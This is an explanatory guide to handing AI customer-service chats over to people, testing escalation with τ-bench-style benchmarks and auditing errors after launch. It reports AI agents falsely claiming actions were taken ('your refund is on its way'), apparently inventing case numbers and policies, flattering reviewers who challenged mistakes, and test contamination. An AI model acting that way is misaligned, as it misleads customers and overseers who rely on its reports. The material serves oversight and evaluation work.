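A full transcript is accurate but slow to read, and Alibaba's workers replied within about 20 seconds on average, with many handling several chats at once. A summary is quicker to read, but it can leave out the most important fact or repeat the agent's mistake. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether a fixed restriction, such as a missing approval, was preserved when one AI agent handed work to another. When a summary left the approval to someone later in the process, an automated auditor found lost information in 28.3% of handovers. It found none when the agents passed on the original state directly. The researchers worded the summaries to create this risk, so ordinary summaries may lose less.

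A short record with fixed fields is a good compromise. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted work, describes a record that lists what has changed, what evidence the first agent saw, what is uncertain, what to verify and what may need undoing. It also warns that the second agent may trust the first agent's interpretation too much. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) includes commitments in its structured format. These matter especially in customer service because the employee may have to keep or withdraw them.

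For Mei, whose return failed because her card was missing, the record could look like this:

| Field | Mei's case | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the handover | The return tool couldn't find the payment method | Tool error |
| Request | "I want to return the steel bottle", $54.04 | Mei's own message |
| Done so far | Identity confirmed; no return submitted | Log |
| Told to the customer | "Your refund is on its way": **false** | Transcript, compared with the log |
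| Deadline | The return period ends on 2 June | Order record and return settings |
| Restriction | Refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card; exceptions need approval | Policy |
| Still unknown | Whether Mei can add a valid card | Nobody has asked her |

Ordinary code should fill in as many fields as possible from the records. If a language model adds a summary, the software should label it as unverified and put the transcript directly below it.

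The employee's first message can show whether she has understood the case. She might write, "I can see your return didn't go through because the card is no longer on your account. Is that still the problem?" Mei can then correct her before the employee acts, without repeating the whole story.

### What the customer is told

Mei needs to know that a person is taking over, how long it will take and what has happened to her refund. The agent shouldn't compose this message freely, since it might promise a transfer that doesn't exist, as Meta's agent may have done. The software should first create the transfer and wait for confirmation, then insert the real waiting time into a prepared text:

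"I haven't been able to submit your return, and I was wrong to say that your refund was on its way. A colleague will join this chat in about ten minutes and can see what you've written. If you can't wait, you can leave an email address and we will reply by noon tomorrow."

From that point, the agent should stop discussing the disputed refund. While Mei waits, it can still answer a separate question, such as when the shop opens, but it should make no more promises and stop trying to resolve the return. The employee who takes over should give her name and say that she is a person. Otherwise Mei may think she is still talking to the program that misled her.

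If the estimated wait grows from ten minutes to thirty, the software should show her the new estimate and offer the email reply again. It should also keep her place in the queue if she closes the window by accident.

### Who corrects a false statement

The prepared message can immediately withdraw a false claim that the agent took an action, because the log shows whether it did and Mei may leave before a person arrives. A person should handle a false statement of policy or an unauthorised promise, since someone has to decide whether the company will honour it. If the agent told Mei that she had 60 days and she waited until day 45, telling her that the limit is actually 30 days doesn't solve her problem.

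The employee who takes over should make this correction herself, before dealing with anything else. She should say which statement was wrong, ask whether Mei has already acted on it, and give the right information. In the Taobao chat, the worker refunded the missing money but never said that the agent's earlier answer had been false. The customer was happy with the refund, but another customer might not know which of the two contradictory answers to believe.

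The person who takes over also needs the authority to put things right. A company could let her honour the AI agent's false promises up to, say, $100 and give her the name of someone who can approve more.

If the company discovers the error after the chat has ended, nobody has taken over the case, so the company needs a named person on each shift to contact the customer. That person should also correct the ticket note and search for other customers who received the same answer. For Cursor's invented rule, a search for "one device" would probably have found some of those customers.

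### When nobody is available

Little published research covers handovers at night or when every employee is busy. The steps below follow from the agent's known weaknesses and would need testing.

1. The software blocks further changes to the disputed order, but still allows lookups.
2. It opens a case and waits for the case system to return a number. Only then can the agent give Mei that number.
3. The agent tells her that nobody is available and when she will hear from someone. The time comes from the staff schedule.
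4. The case keeps the date of her first request. If her return period ends that night, she doesn't lose her refund because the shop had no one at work.
5. In the morning, employees start with the cases that have the nearest deadline or the most serious possible harm. If nobody has opened Mei's case an hour before the promised time, the software alerts a manager.

These steps aren't enough for an injury or a fraud in progress. If the bottle has cut Mei's hand, the agent should give her emergency information and alert an employee on call. If a thief is using her card, she needs the bank's emergency number immediately. A company that can't keep anyone on call should at least display these numbers permanently, so that customers don't depend on the agent to recognise the danger.

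The waiting time must also satisfy any legal right to speak to a person, such as Spain's three minutes or California's appointment within one business day. When a long wait at night is predictable, the agent can mention it at the start of the conversation so that Mei can decide whether to explain her problem now or phone in the morning.

### Reviewers who approve without checking

An employee can be available in time and still approve a wrong refund without checking it. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) report six experiments with 1,370 participants on what they call AI complacency, a tendency not to check AI output even when it contains errors.

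In one experiment, participants played an employee at an electronics shop who had to check a refund request prepared by AI. The customer had reported a missing charger, but the request didn't mention it. Some participants were told to check thoroughly and justify their decision to a manager, while others were told a basic check was enough. People who felt less accountable were more complacent. This link was strongest when the refund procedure was complicated and the participant also had several urgent tasks, as is common at a help desk.

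Complacent participants also accepted more errors. In an experiment with social media posts, each extra point on the complacency scale raised the odds of accepting a false claim about opening hours by about 75%. Complacency had no clear effect on whether participants accepted correct posts.

The evidence is weaker than Axios suggested when it reported, apparently about this paper, that workers failed to check mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Although the researchers assigned the instructions at random, the main calculations use how accountable participants said they felt. A conscientious person may feel accountable and also check carefully, without one causing the other. The participants were also reacting to invented scenarios online, although one experiment recruited 160 retail workers.

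An experiment with a warranty claim suggests evaluating reviewers on the result rather than on whether they followed the procedure. The AI had written a letter blaming a television fault on the customer's power supply, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the set. More complacent participants were more inclined to trust wrong output when they expected to be evaluated on following the procedure, but not when they expected to be evaluated on the result. A completed checklist can therefore give false reassurance if reviewers earn credit just for completing it.

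In the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), rewarding visible checking makes workers more likely to verify the AI's output, though it helps some workers more than others. In practice, managers can often see only a click. A better measure is how many wrong requests a reviewer stops and how many correct ones she rejects, since she could otherwise look careful by rejecting everything.

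More accurate agents may make the reviewer's job harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. It also cites Bastani and Cachon, who found that keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as the AI becomes more accurate. In the earlier example, reviews paid for themselves on refunds above $125 if the reviewer caught 80% of errors. If she catches only 40%, that threshold doubles to $250, and reviews of refunds between $125 and $250 cost more than they save.

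The screen can make checking easier. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people supervising agents that operate a computer, several participants looked mainly at the final result instead of the steps. On the hardest of three tasks, ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. For a refund, the screen should therefore show the order record and Mei's words before the agent's proposal. The software could require the reviewer to select the item and amount herself, then compare her choice with the stored call. That takes a few seconds longer than clicking "approve", but she can't do it without reading the order.

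She should also settle any doubt by checking the order record rather than asking the agent. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged mistakes in an AI model's output, and the model responded with flattery and other attempts to persuade them.

### Dedicated supervisors or mixed roles

A company can have some employees only supervise the agent, or have everyone supervise it alongside their own chats. Alibaba tested only the second arrangement. The workers with the agent also improved at the chats they handled entirely themselves, which became about 2% shorter and were rated 0.091 points higher. They switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one.

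Wang and colleagues explain this by the agent's reduction of the workers' workload. The pay rule may be another reason, since workers could earn a bonus for quality only in their own chats. It would have made sense for a worker with a little more time to spend it on those chats, perhaps at the expense of watching the agent.

This benefit also depends on how few chats the agent handled. At Alibaba, a small gain on 94% of chats outweighed a larger loss on 6%, though the overall change in ratings could be chance. If both effects stayed the same as the agent took on more work, they would cancel out when

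0.412 × *a* = 0.091 × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the agent's share of the chats. That gives about 18%. The effects would probably change as the share grew, but a company whose agent answers most of its customers can't count on better service elsewhere to make up for worse service from the agent.

Dedicated supervisors could notice trouble sooner because they have no chats of their own to answer. But they would spend most of their day with customers the agent has already disappointed. They might become exhausted and gradually lose the skill of solving a problem from start to finish. Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for such workers. Nobody in the Alibaba experiment worked in this role, so its benefits and drawbacks are predictions.

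Rotation may avoid the worst problems of both dedicated and mixed roles. In a team of twelve, two people could watch the agent and take over its chats for two hours before two others replace them. A team of three probably can't spare anyone for this and will have to watch the agent while serving their own customers. It should rely more on automatic checks and on a permanent button for reaching a person, because busy employees will often notice a problem late.

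For some requests, an employee can handle the conversation from the start and use AI only to draft replies. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in another randomised experiment at Taobao. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of the chat, which workers could use, change or ignore. Chats became shorter and ratings rose, while retrials within three days didn't change significantly. But ratings fell and retrials rose for the best workers, who spent more time away from the chat when they used the assistant. A company that offers drafts should let its employees switch them off.

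Whichever arrangement a company chooses, it should pay for the quality of takeovers as well as their number. Judging quality by customer ratings alone would be unfair, since an employee who takes over a chat with an angry customer starts at a disadvantage. Her manager can compare her retrial rate with those of colleagues who took over the same kind of chat, and allow her more time for each chat. Otherwise she has a reason to finish with Mei quickly and move on to an easier customer.

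## Testing escalation before launch and finding missed errors afterwards

An employee can help Mei only if her conversation reaches them. Before launch, a company can use simulated customers to test whether its agent hands over the right conversations. After launch, it has to look for errors that neither the agent nor the customer noticed.

### How the τ-bench tests work

In τ-bench, a second language model plays a customer named Mei, following instructions from Yao and colleagues that the agent never sees. Mei wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages very brief.

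When she ends the conversation, software compares the shop's database with the only correct result, which is a return of the bottle to her credit card and no other change. It also checks that the agent's replies contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output

where *r*_action is 1 if the database is right and *r*_output is 1 if the replies contain the required information. Otherwise each is 0. This check is fast and needs no human judge. But as Yao and colleagues point out, an agent can score 1 and still break the rules, for instance by submitting the return without waiting for Mei's "yes".

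Because an agent may fail a task that it has just completed, the researchers introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of four successes in a row is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

To estimate pass^k for a task from *n* runs with *c* successes, they calculate

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

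which is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate for four in a row is 15/70, or 21%. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which is 99.8% for four attempts at 80%. That suits programming, where a developer can generate four versions and keep one that works, but Mei needs her one return to go right.

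The 41% figure also applies only if every task is equally hard. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and 60% of the time on the rest, its average is still 80%, but its pass^4 is about 56%. In the original experiments, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time, but it did so about 25% of the time. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks. A company that finds the same pattern in its own agent can send those kinds of requests to people.

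### Recent scores and known faults

*J-tau*, the October 2026 Japanese version of these tests, also reports scores on the English originals after correcting a scoring error. The table shows the average success rate on a single attempt.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Airline with the original scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% | 89.3% |
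| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.7% | 50.9% | 52.0% | 93.3% |

The smallest model in the table ranks first under the original scoring. The software treats an empty reply as a technical fault, tries again up to three times, and then leaves the run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its airline runs with empty replies, so the score left out its most common failure. A company that writes its own test should count an empty reply as a failure, because a real customer would have had no answer.

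About 10% of the airline and retail tasks were also faulty. Some leave out which of several payment cards the customer prefers, so the agent has to guess. The test's developers had already repaired more than 75 tasks in a release that *MAD-OPD* (2026) used. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, now uses a cleaned selection of tasks. On the full set, an agent may not be able to score much above 90% without luck.

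The simulated customer causes some failures. In the Japanese retail tasks, GLM-5.2 failed 63 runs, and a judging model attributed 36 of them to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. A company should therefore read a sample of failed runs before it changes its agent.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test built around a fictional bank. The agent has to find the bank's rules in 698 documents, and some of its tools are mentioned only there. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a charge and raise her credit limit. The bank rejects such increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent should handle the increase first, but many agents followed the customer's order. The best agent succeeded in 25.5% of single attempts, and no agent succeeded four times in a row more than 13.4% of the time. Even when the researchers gave the models exactly the right documents,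 the best score was 39.7%.

At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%. That is about twice the best result from March, but the model still failed almost half of its attempts. For a company with hundreds of help pages, these scores are probably a better guide than the 80–90% scored on retail tasks.

None of these scores measures escalation directly. In the airline and retail tasks, transferring a customer changes no order or booking. If Mei's return is possible and the agent transfers her instead, the return is missing from the database and the run fails. But if her card is missing and the right outcome is a transfer, an agent that transfers her leaves the database unchanged, and so does one that only writes "your refund is on its way". Both score 1 unless the task also requires certain information in the reply.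 A company that cares about handovers therefore needs a separate test for them.

### Pairs of nearly identical conversations

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) lists the parts of a task in such a test: a description of the customer's situation, a starting database and the behaviour expected of the agent. To test escalation, the expected behaviour should include the turn at which the agent should hand over to a person, or a note that no handover is needed.

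The most useful test conversations are close to the limit of what the agent may do. For each rule, the company can write two conversations that differ in a single fact.

| Rule | The agent should carry on | The agent should escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $100 are automatic | Mei returns goods worth $99 | She returns goods worth $101 |
| Refunds go to the original payment method | Her card is on her profile | She has removed it and has no gift card |
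| The agent may change an address before dispatch | The parcel is in the warehouse | The parcel left ten minutes ago |
| Injuries go to a person | "The bottle shattered in the sink" | "The bottle shattered in the sink and cut my hand" |
| A person takes over after two failed clarifications | Mei's second answer identifies the item | Her second answer still fits two items |
| A person settles contradictions between records | The help page and the return settings both give 30 days | The help page gives 60 days and the settings give 30 |

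Pairs prevent an agent from scoring well by reacting to a keyword or to the customer's tone. An agent that escalates everything gets half of the conversations right but none of the pairs. One that decides at random also gets half of the conversations right, but only a quarter of the pairs.

The simulated customer needs precise instructions so that the decisive fact appears at a known turn. Shi and colleagues use conditional rules for this. In one example, if the agent freezes all three of her debit cards, the customer mentions that she has found one in a jacket pocket. The shop could similarly have Mei wait until the agent asks where to send the refund before she reveals that she has cancelled her credit card.

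Each pair should have a calm and an irritated version, because an angry customer with a $99 return still doesn't need a person unless she asks for one. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, a variant of τ-bench that varies the customer's personality in this way. The transfer tool should return an error in a few runs, to test whether the agent admits the transfer failed.

People should play some of the customers too. Reviewers checked 194 of Shi and colleagues' conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could ruin the task. This shows that the model followed its script, but real customers may behave differently. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated customers don't reproduce slang, poor grammar or differences in expertise. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable proxies for human ones, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User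 Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated and human users on 165 τ-bench tasks.

NatWest's results also suggest caution about tests with simulated customers. In those tests, the agent that Atreya and colleagues built sorted cases 20% to 31% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu, depending on the model. When bank experts tested it, the improvement was only 16%. The comparison wasn't controlled, so other differences between the tests may explain part of the gap.

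### Scoring the two kinds of mistake

Suppose the shop has 100 pairs and gets this result:

| | Agent escalated | Agent carried on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation warranted | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Escalation not warranted | 9 | 91 | 100 |

The agent made the right decision in 173 of 200 conversations (86.5%), but this average doesn't show the two error rates that matter to the shop. The agent failed to escalate 18% of the conversations that needed a person and escalated 9% of those that didn't. A handover three turns late belongs in the "carried on" column even if the log shows a transfer, because the customer may already have acted on a false answer.

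Half of the test conversations need a person, far more than in daily use. If 300 of the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations need one, the same rates mean 54 missed escalations and 873 unnecessary ones. At €6 each, the unnecessary ones cost €5,238. The missed ones cost €1,296 if the average error costs €24, but €16,200 if it costs €300. These totals are probably too high, because conversations near the limit are harder than most. The shop should calculate the two rates separately for each subject, and accept more unnecessary escalations where errors are expensive.

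The figures are also uncertain because each row has only 100 conversations. The true rate of missed escalations could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 27%. Running each conversation four times shows whether the agent decides consistently, though it doesn't add new situations. The shop can then report the share of pairs that the agent got right in all four runs.

### Splitting the judgement into small questions

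Four runs of 200 conversations make 800 transcripts. Reading them at three minutes each takes 40 hours, so the company may want a model to do most of the scoring. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) replaces one large judgement with small yes-or-no questions and uses ordinary code to combine the answers. Mazza and Levi both work for Plurai, which sells this kind of technology.

One of their tests is among the few public ones that score escalation itself. Under its rule, the agent should escalate when the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. A message that adds a new requirement, question or relevant fact doesn't count. The 286 test conversations include 74 correct escalations, 73 in which the agent correctly carried on, 69 missed escalations and 70 unnecessary ones.

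In the version they publish, the program asks a model two questions:

1. Did the customer raise the same unresolved problem at least three times? The model reads the whole conversation.
2. Does this reply connect the customer with a person? The model reads only the agent's last reply.

If the two yes-or-no answers match, the code marks the agent's decision as correct. The table compares this approach with asking for the verdict directly and with AFlow, which also builds a program but lets the model write out some reasoning.

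| Judging model | Direct question | SCOPE | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% | 87% |

Splitting the question helped a lot, though SCOPE wasn't always the best way to do it. Larger models need the split less. GPT-5.5 got 89% right from the direct question when it reasoned at length. But in another of SCOPE's tests, where a model has to work out which parts of a screen a user means, GPT-5.5 didn't always give the same answer across five runs in 37% of cases. For two cheaper models running SCOPE's program, that figure was only 5–7%.

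A stronger model writes the program and revises it based on its mistakes, while other models generate conversations meant to expose errors. In one of these, a customer asks for a refund because a blender hasn't arrived. She then checks the tracking page, which shows that someone at her address signed for the parcel. She disputes this and asks for a refund twice more. The program counted three requests and flagged the agent for failing to escalate. Under the rule, her second message doesn't count because the lost parcel has become a disputed delivery, so the agent was right to carry on.

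Many companies would want a person to handle that disputed delivery anyway. The test measures whether an agent followed one rule, not whether the customer needed a person. A company has to write questions for each of its own rules, including those on injuries, amounts and missing payment methods. Ordinary code can check some of these, such as whether a refund exceeded $100.

The question about the reply has a more serious weakness. A reply counts as an escalation if it tells the customer that a person will contact her, so the reply in which Meta's agent apparently invented a case number would count too. The company should answer this question from the transfer log instead.

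It should also save both answers, because two mistakes can cancel each other out. If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the final verdict is right in

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of conversations, including 1% in which both answers were wrong. Separate answers also provide the figures for the two-by-two table.

### Measuring results after launch

Tests cover only the situations someone thought of, so the company also has to measure what happens to real customers. Containment doesn't measure this, because customers who gave up or believed a false answer count as successes. Other measures each reveal part of the problem.

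| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrial rate | Problems that the agent didn't solve | Customers who gave up, or who still believe a false answer |
| Reversal rate, the share of the agent's actions that an employee later undoes | Wrong refunds, cancellations and address changes | False statements, and errors that favour a customer who keeps quiet |
| Complaint rate | Serious errors, often with a screenshot as evidence | Customers who don't complain, and recent errors |
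| Random audit | Errors of any kind, including those nobody noticed | Rare errors, unless the sample is very large |

For example, the agent might contain 8,000 of 10,000 conversations. Within 30 days, 1,100 of these customers ask about the same problem again, employees reverse the agent's action for another 150, and 50 others complain. That leaves at most 6,700 solved conversations, which is 67% of the total rather than 80%.

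The time limit affects which errors the retrial rate catches. If Mei relies on the outdated 60-day return period and sends her bottle back on day 45, a seven-day rate will miss the error. A company could measure the rate over seven days for quick feedback and again over 90 days to catch later errors.

The measure also has to connect conversations across channels. Moffatt applied for Air Canada's bereavement fare six days after asking the chatbot about it, so even a seven-day measure would have included the application only if the airline had linked it to the chat. The application alone wouldn't have shown that anything was wrong, but the airline's refusal would have.

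A repeat contact doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. A customer may get a correct answer about her refund and still ask again three days later because she is worried. The company should compare the agent's rate of repeat contacts with that of employees who handle the same subject, preferably after randomly assigning customers to the agent or an employee.

### How many conversations to read

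Of these measures, only a random audit can find a false answer that satisfied the customer. Each month, an employee reads, say, 300 randomly chosen conversations and compares them with the logs and the current policies. Before she starts, the company should define what counts as a serious error, for example a false report that an action was taken, an injury that the agent overlooked or a wrong answer that could cost a customer more than $20.

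If she finds none, the true rate may still be above zero. With a true rate *p*, the chance of finding no error in 300 conversations is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

So about 100 of the month's 10,000 conversations could contain a serious error even though the audit found none. When an audit finds no errors, dividing three by the number of conversations checked gives roughly the highest likely error rate. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the company would need to check about 3,000 conversations and find no serious errors. At four minutes each, that would take 200 hours instead of 20.

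If the employee finds one serious error in 300 conversations, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. If she finds three, it rises to about 2.6%. These calculations also assume that she notices every error. If she notices only 80% of them, the true rate could be as high as about 1.25% even when she finds none. The company can measure how many she notices by secretly adding some conversations with known errors to her sample.

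The audit can miss a cluster of errors by chance. If an outdated help page has affected 40 of the 10,000 conversations, a sample of 300 has only a 70% chance of including at least one of them. The nightly comparison of records is therefore still needed.

The company can read more conversations on risky subjects as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations are about refunds. The employee reads 150 of these and finds six errors, then reads 150 of the others and finds one. The estimated total is

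1,000 × 6/150 + 9,000 × 1/150 = 100

or 1% of all conversations. Dividing the seven errors by 300 would give 2.3%, which is too high because refunds made up half of the sample.

### Why flagged conversations aren't enough

Many companies prefer to read only the conversations that their detectors flag, since these contain more errors. This works well for finding customers who need help, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the agent fails. In the earlier example, the detector missed 30 conversations that needed a person, and someone who read only the flagged ones would find none of them.

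The missed conversations also differ from the flagged ones. A frustration detector will flag Mei when she complains, but not when she thanks the agent for a false answer. If the company improves its agent using only flagged conversations, the agent may get better at calming customers without giving fewer false answers.

Auditing a random sample of conversations can measure what share of serious errors the detectors miss. If a year of audits finds 20 serious errors and the detectors had flagged 12, they catch roughly 60%. With so few errors, the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, but the eight missed conversations may already show what kind of check is lacking.

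### What a model can judge

A language model could read all 10,000 conversations, but its judgments need to be checked against people's, especially on empathy and frustration, where NatWest's judging model often disagreed with the experts. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside voice agents, recommends comparing judging models, in every language the test covers, with human raters who don't know which model produced each call.

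High agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If 1% of conversations contain a serious error, a judge that approves every conversation agrees with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time but finds none of the errors. The company should therefore measure what share of the real errors the judge finds and what share of the good conversations it wrongly flags.

Even then, a judge is a poor instrument for estimating a low error rate. Suppose it finds 70% of errors, wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, and flags 5.65% of conversations in total. The corrected estimate is

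(0.0565 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 1%

If the judge flags only 4% of the good conversations, the same calculation gives 2.5%. A false-alarm rate one percentage point lower thus more than doubles the estimated error rate. The company would need people to check thousands of conversations to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough.

A judge is more useful for choosing which conversations people read. In this example, about one in eight flagged conversations contains a serious error, compared with one in a hundred in a random sample. The company should keep the random sample for measuring the error rate and use the judge's flags to find more customers who need help.

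### When the company finds a false answer

Suppose an audit finds the outdated help page from the earlier example, which led the agent to promise customers 60 days for returns instead of 30. Each customer who got that answer may still be relying on it. The following steps are a proposal and would need adapting to the company's systems.

#### Stop the agent on that subject

The shop should first block the agent from answering questions about return periods and send those questions to an employee. The block should be in code, not in the agent's instructions. The agent can still handle other subjects. If the shop can't block a single subject, it may have to switch off the whole agent, as Who Gives A Crap did. Someone should also correct the help page at once, because customers can read it too, and keep a copy of the old version as evidence.

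#### Find everyone who received the answer

Searching by source is more reliable than searching for "60 days", because the agent may have written "two months" or "until 2 July" instead. If the logs record which passages the agent received before each reply, the shop can list every conversation since the policy change in which the agent received the outdated page.

There might be 420 such conversations, of which 310 contain the false answer in some form. A language model can sort them, but an employee should check a sample of the 110 it excluded. The list should also include conversations in which an employee repeated the answer from the same page or a ticket note.

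The shop can't identify some customers because they used the chat without logging in. For them, it can publish a correction on the help page and in the chat window. A public correction is also necessary when the false answer has spread beyond the chat, as Cursor's invented rule did on Reddit.

#### Correct and compensate

The shop should begin with customers who have already lost money or whose deadline is close. If the warehouse refused someone's return on day 45, an employee should reopen the case and pay the refund without waiting for a complaint. Customers who haven't returned anything yet need a message such as this:

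"On 5 May our automated assistant told you that you had 60 days to return your bottle. Our normal limit is 30 days. Because we gave you the wrong information, we will accept your return until 2 July. I'm sorry for the mistake."

The message should identify the false statement, since a general notice about return periods may not make Mei realise that the answer she received was wrong. It should come from an employee who can handle her reply.

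Honouring the false answer is often cheaper than arguing about it. If 40 of the 310 customers return goods late, at an average of $54.04, the refunds come to about $2,160, and the shop gets the goods back. The shop could instead ask customers to prove that they relied on the answer, but an employee would have to judge every case, and honest customers would feel accused. Deciding case by case makes more sense for large sums or implausible promises.

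The opposite error needs a different remedy. If the agent had said 14 days instead of 30, some customers would have kept goods they wanted to return. The shop would have no requests from them to reopen, so it should give them a new return period starting on the day of the correction. If the false answer was about safety, such as whether a cracked bottle can hold boiling water, an employee should phone the customers instead of emailing them.

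#### Fix the source

An error may come from the help page, the search, a tool or the agent's choice between passages. Wu and colleagues replay old conversations to find which stage failed. In one set of questions, their search placed the right help article among the first 50 results 97% of the time, but in first place only 56% of the time. Switching to a larger language model, GPT-4o, changed the accuracy of the final choice by less than one percentage point.

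The researchers instead retrained the component that ranks the results. On 200 conversations they had kept aside, the share with the right outcome rose from 86.5% to 88.5%. That is only four more conversations, so the improvement could be chance. Keeping conversations aside is still good practice because it can reveal whether a correction has damaged answers on other subjects.

For the return period, the shop should also find out why the page was out of date. If one employee changes the return settings and another has to remember to update the help page, the same error will happen again. The help page could take the number directly from the settings.

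#### Add the case to the tests

The shop should turn the false answer into two new test conversations, one where both records give 30 days and the agent should answer, and one where the records contradict each other and it should escalate. It should also write several versions with different products and wording, so that the agent can't pass by reproducing one corrected sentence.

Some of these versions must stay out of the agent's prompt and training data. *TAU-bench Airline*, another Princeton leaderboard, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's examples included tasks from the test. A company could make the same mistake if a developer pastes a failed conversation into the prompt as an example and then uses that conversation to check whether the problem is solved.

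When the agent passes both the new and old tests, the shop can lift the block. For the first week, an employee should read every conversation about return periods, because a test with simulated customers has already missed this error.
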